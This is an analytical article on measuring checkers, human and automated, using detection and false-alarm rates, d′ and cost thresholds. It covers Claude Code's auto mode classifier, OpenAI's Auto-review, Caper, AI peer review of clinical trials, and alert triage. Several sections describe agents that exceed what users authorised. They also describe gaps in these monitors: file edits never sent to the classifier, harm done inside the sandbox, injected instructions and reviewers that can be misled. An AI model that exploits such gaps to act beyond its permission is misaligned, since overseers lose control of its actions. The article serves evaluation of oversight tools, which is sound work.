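Adding testers to the classifier adds less than their overall block rate of 13.6% might suggest, because a second check helps only with cases the first one missed. Testers blocked 6 of the classifier's 116 misses (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. If the two had erred independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the misses, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

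The paired formula gives the classifier a lead of 75.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.7. This treats the 1,053 commands as independent cases, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If there were only 20 different commands and the classifier reliably missed two of them, its detection rate would still be about 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 70% to 97%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the human rate, so the classifier clearly caught more than people did, though its exact detection rate is uncertain.

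The 0.6-point gain also depends on people continuing to check as they did in the study. They might check more carefully if they saw fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. But users may also reject a harmless plan because they would rather do the job another way.

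In real use, many dangerous commands would never have reached a person. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and about 48% of active command-line users had standing rules that allowed every shell command or were nearly as broad. If a quarter of dangerous commands came up in sessions without prompts, and people blocked 13.6% of the rest, the overall human detection rate would be about 10%.

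### The missing false-alarm rates

The study reported how often each checker stopped a dangerous command, but not how often it stopped a harmless one. Without that second rate, neither d′ can be computed. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have matched the human result without any ability to recognise danger. The table gives each checker's d′ for several assumed false-alarm rates:

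| Assumed false-alarm rate | Testers' d′ | Classifier's d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.23 | 3.55 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 3.11 |
| 13.6% | 0.00 | 2.33 |
| 20% | −0.26 | 2.07 |

The 3% row is a reasonable guess for people, because users reject 3% of all permission prompts in real work, where most prompts are harmless. The testers may have behaved differently.

The two checkers can have different false-alarm rates, so the rows need not match. If the testers' rate was 3%, the classifier would have had to block about 67% of harmless commands for its d′ to be as low as theirs, which would make it unusable. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Gusto, a company that uses it, reported at least one block in only about 10% of sessions. Anthropic had also reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic in March. These figures come from other settings,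 but they make it very likely that the classifier discriminated better than the testers on this kind of command.

The decline over a session is harder to interpret. If testers refused 5% of harmless commands at the start and 1% later on, their d′ was about 0.7 both times and they had only become more willing to approve. If they refused 5% throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.7 to zero. A company that wanted to keep human approval would need to know which had happened, because shorter sessions might restore attention if d′ fell, but different instructions might be enough if testers had only become more willing to approve.

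Anthropic could have collected the missing rate with little extra work. Each session already contained ordinary prompts, so the vendor would only have had to count how many the tester refused, and Anthropic could have run the classifier on the same commands.

There are other reasons for caution. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a destructive command and knew less about what it would destroy. That could have made them less careful, though knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, on commands that it describes as clearly dangerous. Testing a classifier on clear examples of the actions it is meant to block tends to produce a high detection rate. Anthropic recorded the human decisions, but solving this problem requires someone else to choose the cases.

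### Attacks written by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied such cases in a two-week project with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested the classifier on those attacks and on others Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

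This was a paired comparison of two versions of the same tool. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. With 1,000 attacks and an original miss rate of 12%, that would mean about 60 new catches and 18 new misses. An organisation that looked only at the overall rate would not learn that an update had made the tool miss some attacks it used to catch.

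The unseen attacks are the better evidence, because Anthropic had adjusted the classifier in response to the shared ones. But the company gives no false-alarm rate for this test either, so a lower threshold could explain some of the improvement. Anthropic warns against applying the 7% figure to real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, tested whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even without the additional safeguards, only 0.09% succeeded on average against the company's latest models. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without help, the result is very weak evidence of how many attacks the classifier would detect. Measuring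 that would mean running the classifier on harmful actions that a model had attempted.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports a far worse result for the same product. The test was based on 128 requests for routine maintenance of software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the limits vague, such as how much the agent was allowed to affect or how risky its steps could be. The question for each action was whether it stayed within what the user had authorised.

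The agent produced 253 actions that changed something. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the work, gives the four overall counts. Combined with the rates that Ji and colleagues report for the actions that reached the classifier, they yield this breakdown:

| | Reached the classifier | Did not reach it | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
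| Unsafe, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Safe, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Safe, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |
| Miss rate | 70.3% | 100% | 81.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 31.9% | 0% | 19.8% |

Auto mode's 81% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. It blocked 19.0% of the unsafe actions and 19.8% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of −0.03. For the 160 actions that reached the classifier, d′ is −0.06. Both d′ values have a margin of error of about 0.4, so on these cases the classifier showed no measurable ability to tell authorised from unauthorised actions. The misses therefore can't be explained by a reluctance to block that a lower threshold would correct.

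The tool did respond to signs of danger. According to BestHub, its false-alarm rate was 9.2% when the researchers set the risk low and 34.8% when they set it high. Its miss rate fell from 94.4% to 77.6% as the actions affected more objects. A classifier that reacts to how dangerous an action looks will do well when the dangerous actions are also the unauthorized ones, as in Anthropic's study, but badly when authorization depends only on what the user meant.

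The other reason for the high miss rate is that the classifier doesn't check every action. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which never go to the classifier. Agents sometimes used a file edit to do what they would otherwise have done with a command. If the classifier had checked those edits and caught them at the same rate as the other unsafe actions, the overall miss rate would have been 70.3%. The unchecked edits therefore account for about 11 points of the 81% miss rate, and the ambiguity of the requests probably explains much of the rest.

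Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's earlier miss rate of 17% to a different workload and do not think the two results conflict. Neither figure is a general miss rate for the product. To predict what auto mode would miss at a given company, we would need to know how often its employees give vague instructions and how often the agent then oversteps them. The classifier has also changed since April. Anthropic now gives it more information about the state of the code before destructive commands, which might help with some of these cases.

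The reference verdicts may also contain errors. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, judged the actions, and it may have made some of the same mistakes as the classifier, although people checked its verdicts.

The stress test had no human participants, so it can't show that people would have done better. There is good reason to think some would, because a user who writes a vague request usually knows what they meant, and neither a classifier nor a hired tester does. Anthropic's testers judged clearly dangerous commands in projects that weren't theirs, so their results leave out the cases where the real user has the greatest advantage. A fairer test would let developers give instructions in their own projects and then measure how well they and the classifier recognise actions that go beyond those instructions.

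### Planted errors in clinical trial reports

Peer review provides another comparison on the same cases, although the results for people and for the tool are 18 years apart. In a study published in 2008, researchers planted errors in three reports of clinical trials and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says 607 reviewers took part. *Keep calm and carry on* says there were nine major and five minor errors, and that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each report. On average, they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors.

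A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California extended this study to 15 language models. It published the results in October 2026 as a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. As the Polish technology site Geekweek reported, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. The weakest model found more than half. (An average of 2.6 out of nine is 29%, so the 27% probably rests on a slightly different count.)

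The models were also much faster, taking between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review on average. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that people took nearly two hours in a trial of reviewer training at the *BMJ*.

The preprint acknowledges a serious objection to the size of the gap, which is that nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop reading, and many may have done so. A reviewer who could have found seven of the nine major errors but stopped after three would have scored 33%. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that comparing the averages was somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking.

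A fair comparison depends on whether the item being checked is the individual error or the whole manuscript. Authors who want to correct their paper need to know about each error, so an incomplete list is a failure. But when the decision is whether to publish the manuscript, a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has already caught the faulty item. The 27% therefore fairly measures the share of errors reviewers reported under ordinary instructions, but it probably understates the share they could find.

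Journals also tend to use more than one reviewer. Three people who each independently found 27% of the errors would together find 61%. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws. Using several reviewers would narrow the gap with the models but not close it. The models had another advantage, because they learned from current guidelines for clinical trials, and some of those standards were not yet in common use in 2008. A cleaner experiment would ask today's reviewers to list every flaw in the same manuscripts, which would also remove this advantage.

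The preprint included unaltered manuscripts as controls, and the models reported problems in 14% to 29% of cases. They reported faults even in articles from leading journals such as *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, most often that the results didn't sufficiently support the conclusions. Some of these complaints may be right. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for errors in published AI papers because publication doesn't guarantee that a paper is free of them. Experts would have to examine each complaint before anyone could calculate the models' false-alarm rate.

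The human reviewers have no such rate because all three manuscripts in the 2008 study contained planted errors. The experiment therefore has the same gap as Anthropic's.

The models might also have seen the old manuscripts, or even the list of planted errors, during training. Rust's team therefore repeated the test on 58 trials published in 2026, most of which had appeared after the models' training ended, and gave the models no internet access. Detection reached 99%, which memory of the 2008 material can't explain. This second test supports the models' detection rate, but it doesn't show how large their lead over human reviewers is, because no human reviewers took part.

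Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested earlier models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and no model scored much above 21%. Newer models would probably do better. Until the same models are run on both kinds of error, we can't tell how much of the gap between 21% and 96% comes from better models and how much from easier errors.

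Rust has said that he will no longer review papers without AI, and that leaving people to evaluate medical research alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. His results are a good reason to add a model to the review of clinical trials. Whether a model could replace the reviewers depends partly on whether it catches the same errors they do. The best model caught 96% of the planted errors, so people could add at most 4 percentage points. But Rust wants people to concentrate on a paper's novelty and its place in the wider field, and the experiment didn't test either.

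Another study addressed the complaint that unpaid reviewers don't try very hard. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University took 134 reviews from a service that pays its reviewers well and had a Claude model review the same papers. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair it judged. The human reviewers were a fairer comparison than those in the 2008 study, but the results only show which review the judges preferred, and a clearer, more thorough review can still miss the error that invalidates the paper.

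## Setting the tool's alert threshold and checking effort

A test on shared cases shows how a tool performs at one setting, usually the one its supplier chose. Most tools let their owner change how readily they raise an alert, and tools built on language models often also let the owner change how thoroughly they examine each item. Both settings affect how many errors get through and how much work the alerts create.

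### Weighing misses against false alarms

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on what each kind of mistake costs. Gadala (2017), in *Automation Bias*, gives a formula that the psychologist John Swets published in 1992. In simplified form, the tool should flag an item when its evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

β = (1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

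and b is the base rate. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse off the organisation is than after a correct pass, including the time someone spends reading the alert. The cost of a miss is how much worse off it is than after a hit. If the two humps are equally wide, the threshold c equals ln(β)/d′.

Tool B from the earlier example has a d′ of 2.68 and checks items of which 1% are faulty. Its best settings for four cost ratios are:

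| A miss costs as much as | β | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags per 10,000 items | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 9.9 | 69% | 1.4% | 208 | 31 |
| 44 false alarms | 2.3 | 85% | 5% | 580 | 15 |
| 100 false alarms | 0.99 | 91% | 9.1% | 988 | 9 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.099 | 99% | 32% | 3,230 | 1 |

Tool B's original setting, 85% detection at 5% false alarms, is therefore best only if a miss costs the customer about 44 times as much as a false alarm. A rough estimate of this ratio is usually good enough, but being off by a factor of ten is much more expensive. If the true ratio is 100, the original setting costs 11% more than the best setting, while the setting for a ratio of 10 costs 83% more.

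Even a rough estimate can be hard to make when lives are at stake. Gadala lists simpler policies that Swets described for such cases. Engineers who build detectors for aircraft malfunctions may try to catch every fault and ignore false alarms, while other organisations worry about false alarms only when they exceed a fixed limit.

### OpenAI's rule for its code reviewer

OpenAI has an automated reviewer that comments on proposed code changes, both inside the company and for outside customers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they want it to report a possible bug only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

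value = P(correct) × saving − verification cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm damage

The saving is what the author gains from learning about a real problem. The author pays the verification cost either way, because someone has to read the comment and inspect the code before knowing whether it is right. Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth reporting:

minimum probability = (verification cost + false-alarm damage) / (saving + false-alarm damage)

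Trębacz and colleagues don't publish the costs they used. Suppose that verification takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage, for example through an unnecessary rewrite.

| Finding | Saving if correct | Value at 50% probability | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug that destroys data | 2,400 min | 1,180 min | 1.2% |
| Ordinary bug | 120 min | 40 min | 21% |
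| Minor bug | 30 min | −5 min | 60% |
| Typo in a comment | 5 min | −17.5 min | never worth reporting |

The typo isn't worth reporting even at 100% certainty, because reading the comment takes more time than the correction saves. Trębacz and colleagues give the similar example of a typo in a personal research notebook. The table also shows why using one threshold for all findings is wasteful. With a 60% threshold, the tool wouldn't report a data-destroying bug that it rated 50% likely.

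The minimum applies to each finding separately, so a tool's overall precision doesn't show whether its threshold is right. If a reviewer reports 100 ordinary bugs, of which 90 are each 90% likely to be real and 10 are each 5% likely, its precision is about 82%, but it should not have reported the other 10.

OpenAI accepts slightly lower detection in exchange for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. If a reviewer catches 85% of bugs but half the teams switch it off, it catches about 43% across the company, which is less than the 60% caught by a weaker reviewer that every team leaves on. This argument depends on how people react to false alarms, which the formula includes only if someone counts lost trust as part of the damage.

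A language model seldom has an adjustable threshold setting, so its owner sets the threshold through instructions. OpenAI's reviewer accepts guidelines ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible. Rewording a task can also move the threshold by accident. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model review single steps of scientific programs. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the model flagged 87.7% of the faulty steps and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes objecting that one step did not solve the entire problem. After Dong rewrote the instructions around the single step, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.67 to 0.97 and the threshold (c) from −0.82 to −0.12, so most of the change was in the threshold.

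### The opposite setting for training

OpenAI also uses automated checks to grade the code that a model writes during training, where it prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Nobody has to read each alert, so verification takes almost no time. The checks can also use additional information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the programmer intended. If verification takes no time and a false alarm does as much harm as losing two minutes, the minimum probability for flagging an ordinary bug falls from 21% to 1.6%.

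False alarms still do some harm in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that learns to pass an oversensitive check may start writing overly cautious or stylised code. They therefore train the human-facing reviewer as a separate task.

### What the 52.7% figure measures

Inside OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is evidence about precision because it describes what happened to code the tool had flagged. It is only a rough measure, since an author may ignore a real bug, or accept a needless change because Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, offers to make it.

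The fix rate doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer leaves 1,000 comments and 527 of them lead to fixes for real bugs. The fix rate is 52.7% no matter how many bugs the code contained, but the detection rate is 88% if it contained 600 and 11% if it contained 5,000.

Trębacz and colleagues also compare code by origin. They found that developers acted on 53% of the reviewer's comments on code written by people and 46% of those on code written entirely by Codex, and they take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on the model's own work. But the same underlying model generates and reviews the code. If it fails to recognize some of its own errors, the reviewer won't comment on them, and the share of comments that developers act on won't change. As evidence about missed errors, OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes need later bug fixes,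 but it gives no figures.

### Two-stage filtering in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode checks actions in two stages to avoid having to choose between many false alarms and many misses. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, a fast filter first passes or flags each action without reasoning, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the filter passes the action, it runs. If the filter flags it, the same model examines the same input again, reasoning step by step, and blocks the action only if this second check also finds it dangerous.

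The fast filter alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. The full pipeline had rates of 0.4% and 17%. For 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, this would mean:

| | Fast filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 8,492 | 400 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |
| d′ | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| c | −0.07 | 0.85 |

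The slower check runs on only 8.6% of actions, which keeps costs down. It releases about 8,090 safe actions and 10 dangerous ones, or roughly 780 safe actions for each additional miss. Under the cost rule, adding the check is worthwhile if a miss is less than 780 times as bad as a false alarm. The slower check can't catch a dangerous action that the fast filter passed, so the pipeline's miss rate can't be lower than the filter's. The filter therefore needs a low threshold.

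Anthropic limits the disruption from false alarms by giving Claude the reason for each block. Claude usually finds another way to do the task, so most false alarms lead to one retry. But with the fast filter alone, false alarms would reach the limit of 20 blocks per session after about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 for the full pipeline.

The increase in d′ suggests that the slower check does more than raise the threshold. If Anthropic had raised the fast filter's threshold enough to reach a false-alarm rate of 0.4% without the slower check, the model predicts that the filter would have caught only 59% of dangerous actions instead of 83%.

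These d′ values may be misleading because each combines a false-alarm rate and a miss rate from different sets of cases. The false alarms come from 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents, most of them probably easy to recognise as safe, and the misses come from 52 actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Ji and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 31.9% on requests with unclear limits, so d′ may be much lower where safe and dangerous actions look alike. The difference between the stages is more reliable than either value, because both stages were tested on the same cases. d′ improved similarly on the 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, from 3.5 for the fast filter to 4.2 for the pipeline, although the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

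In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, although its later study of 1,053 testers suggests that few people do.

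### Better evidence instead of a different threshold

Some dangerous actions can't be separated from safe ones at any threshold, because the tool lacks the information that distinguishes them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command for deleting temporary files and rebuilding a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it may remove only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A checker that reads only the command has to treat both cases alike, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate and its d′ is zero.

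Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files the command changes, which passwords or keys it reads and which network connections it attempts. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the project to its earlier state.

Researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe versions. Giving the checker a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while letting it observe the actual effects reduced both.

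The tasks suited Caper because Wu and colleagues built them around harm that the command's text doesn't reveal. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from another benchmark, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and at least 14.8% with the other systems. The six systems included Claude Code's auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure Anthropic's product as customers use it. Caper has to disable outside network access during the trial run because restoring the project can't retrieve data already sent out.

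### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex avoids many checks by restricting what the agent can do without permission. The agent normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can edit files in one folder and run local commands but can't reach the internet. It has to ask before doing anything else. Auto-review sends those requests to a separate agent instead of to the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Auto-review checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

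OpenAI measured detection mainly on synthetic cases:

| Test | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Actions that go beyond what the user wanted | 90.3% |
| Hidden malicious instructions, three types of attack | 99.3% |
| Hidden malicious instructions, all types of attack | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

According to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the misses that lower the third figure were attacks the reviewer judged too minor to block, and researchers often agreed. In the MonitoringBench test, the reviewer got credit for a whole sequence of actions if it would have rejected any one of them, which is easier than catching a particular dangerous action.

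OpenAI measured usability by running Auto-review on requests that users had already approved, and it accepted 99.1% of them. The false-alarm rate was 0.9% if the users were always right, but if they had approved some dangerous requests, some of the denials were correct. OpenAI's two rates, like Anthropic's, come from different sets of cases. The two companies also used different sets from each other, so readers can't tell from the published figures which classifier is better.

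Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it misses any harm done inside it. If 20 of 100 dangerous actions were inside the sandbox and the reviewer caught 90.3% of the other 80, overall detection would be about 72%. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

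Auto-review did less well in an outside evaluation, which Trajectory Labs carried out and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. This reduction of about 69% is well below the 99.3% detection rate in OpenAI's test. However, the attacks were different, and some used a browser and may never have reached the reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version.

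### How much effort to spend on each item

Lowering a threshold makes a tool flag more items on the same evidence, whereas a more thorough check gathers more evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, tested how much the extra evidence helps. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures from three companies. It could look up one line of a company's official accounts at a time, so nine lookups were enough to check every figure in a brief. At each level of effort, Lijo planted one wrong figure in each of 25 briefs and counted how many the reviewer corrected.

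The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The rate with one lookup was higher than the 15% expected from choosing a line at random, so the reviewer had some idea of where to look. After that, each lookup added about 8 or 9 percentage points. These rates are uncertain because there were only 25 briefs per level. The 95% interval for one lookup runs from 17% to 52%.

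Lijo told the reviewer that a lookup cost 3 minutes and an error that reached the client cost 600. With these costs and the measured detection rates, the expected cost per brief in minutes is:

| Share of briefs with an error | No lookups | 1 lookup | 3 lookups | 9 lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 11 | 15 | 27 |
| 5% | 30 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| 10% | 60 | 44 | 40 | 27 |
| 30% | 180 | 125 | 103 | 27 |

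A full check is clearly best when at least one brief in ten contains an error. When only 2% or 5% do, a single lookup is slightly better than checking everything or checking nothing. But when the reviewer could choose how many lookups to make, it made either none or all nine in 96% of 120 reviews, and it switched between the two roughly at the point where a full check became worthwhile.

Choosing the right amount of checking therefore requires knowing the error rate. In another experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer model that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Checking took 21 minutes less per brief, but the additional errors added 135 minutes. The reviewer was no worse at recognising errors, since it corrected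 the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

Lijo tested one model on one task with very clear answers, since a lookup settled whether a figure was right. Trębacz and colleagues found that a small budget was enough for OpenAI's code reviewer to catch a large share of known serious bugs, and that more effort mostly reduced false alarms. When they cut the budget, detection fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. An earlier version of the reviewer had found all the bugs in this test, and people had confirmed them, so any new bugs the reviewer found by working longer didn't count.

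An organisation can also spend more effort by running the same check several times, but the result depends on how it combines the answers. Dong had a model read 110 faulty programs that had already passed a basic set of tests. One reading caught 10.7% of them. Eight readings caught 30.0% when one report of a fault was enough to flag a program, but they also flagged 16.0% of correct programs, which gives a d′ of only 0.47. Flagging an item if any reading reports a problem raises both detection and false alarms. Blocking only if both checks report a problem, as Anthropic's pipeline does, lowers both.

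Combining different kinds of checks can work better than repeating the same one. Dong planted errors in 140 small scientific datasets. A conventional program that tested the data against written rules flagged 92 of them, a language model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The program raised no false alarms on 140 clean datasets, and the model raised four. The program caught errors that the model missed, such as duplicated rows, and the model caught errors that the program missed, such as an average radius that was impossibly small because someone had mixed up the units.

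### More alerts than people can read

The cost rule assumes that someone will read every alert. When staff don't have time to do that, the rule must also count the faulty items they miss because they were reading false alarms. Suppose Tool B flags 580 of a day's 10,000 items, including 85 of the 100 faulty ones, but staff can read only 290 alerts. If they read a random half, they will see about 43 faulty items. Raising the threshold until the tool flags only 290 items lowers its detection rate from 85% to 75%, but staff will then see about 75 faulty items. Sorting the alerts by score and reading the top 290 has the same effect.

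Computer security teams often receive more alerts than they can investigate. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company's security centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, and that analysts consider more than 51% of them false. At ten minutes each, reading every alert would take about 71 full-time staff. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) notes that many teams leave a substantial share of their alerts uninvestigated. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the data breach at the American retailer Target as an example of the danger, because security software had raised alerts that were lost among the others.

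When errors are rare, even a tool that misses few of them can leave people with many false alerts to check. Gadala cites a calculation for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software detected 84% of cancers but placed an average of 1.59 false marks per healthy woman. With 62 cancers and 6,050 healthy women, radiologists would have to dismiss about 180 false marks for every correct one.

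How many false or unimportant alerts people tolerate depends partly on how long each one takes to dismiss. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that Google found developers routinely ignored or disabled code-checking programs with a false-positive rate above about 10%, and that it now requires programs on its Tricorder platform to stay below that. In this field, "false-positive rate" often means the share of alerts that are false, which is one minus precision. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) argues that such programs can be worth using even with a false-positive rate of around 20% and many more alerts that are correct but unimportant, because the code's owner can dismiss an irrelevant alert quickly. People who don't know the code may need much longer.

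In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 alerts at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The alerts came from a program that searches the company's advertising software for bugs without running it. Developers inspected every alert, and dedicated reviewers then checked their verdicts. Of the 433 alerts, 105 were real bugs and 328 (76%) were false. Inspecting an alert took 10 to 20 minutes on average. At 15 minutes each, inspecting all of them would take about 108 hours, or about an hour for each real bug.

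Du and colleagues then tested language models as a filter between the program and the developers. The best method, which combined a language model with further analysis of the code, removed 94% to 98% of the false alerts. If it kept every real bug, precision would rise from 24% to between 84% and 94%. The methods they tested took 2 to 110 seconds per alert and cost at most 12 cents per alert, so processing the whole set would have cost about $52 with the most expensive method.

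Du and colleagues report high detection for the filter, but any real bugs it discards must still be weighed against the time it saves. Removing about 96% of the false alerts saves roughly 79 hours of inspection. If the filter also discarded 5 of the 105 real bugs, it would be worthwhile only if each missed bug led to less than about 16 hours of work. The data include only alerts that Tencent's program raised, so they can't be used to estimate how many bugs the program missed, and a filter applied to those alerts can't recover the missed bugs.

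## How people check when they can see the tool's verdict

Many organisations have people review a tool's alerts, or check every item with the tool's verdict on the screen. These people can use both the item and the verdict as evidence, and may misuse either. They may accept a false alarm that the item contradicts (a commission error) or overlook a fault because the tool raised no alarm (an omission error). Both are forms of automation bias. They may also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct alerts because the tool has raised so many false ones.

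Commission errors can do great harm. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how a faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful embezzlement prosecutions of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. The system's users accepted its figures, although it was very unlikely that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

### Skitka's experiment with students

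*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) credits Mosier and colleagues with introducing the term "automation bias" in a study of pilots in simulated flights. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka then tested whether people miss more with a tool than without one.

Eighty students performed a simplified flying task. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The average numbers of correct responses were:

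| | Events | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Monitor silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Monitor wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(For the silent events, any response counted as correct. The 6.0 follows by subtraction.)

Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the monitor also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, but they did better overall because it was usually right. On average, each correct announcement added 0.13 correct responses, and each missing or wrong one removed 0.52. If people responded the same way at other error rates, the monitor would improve overall performance as long as it was right more than four times as often as it was wrong.

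The students estimated that the monitor announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain these errors. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon's explanation that people knowingly depend on imperfect tools to save effort for other tasks. That may be part of the reason, but Skitka's students followed the target no better with the monitor than without it.

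### Compliance, reliance and false alarms

Meyer, whose work Alberdi and colleagues summarise, distinguishes compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (taking no action because there was no alarm). Too much compliance causes commission errors, and too much reliance causes omission errors. The distinction is useful because compliance and reliance can change separately. For example, a tool that often raises false alarms but rarely misses a fault gives people a reason to comply less and rely more.

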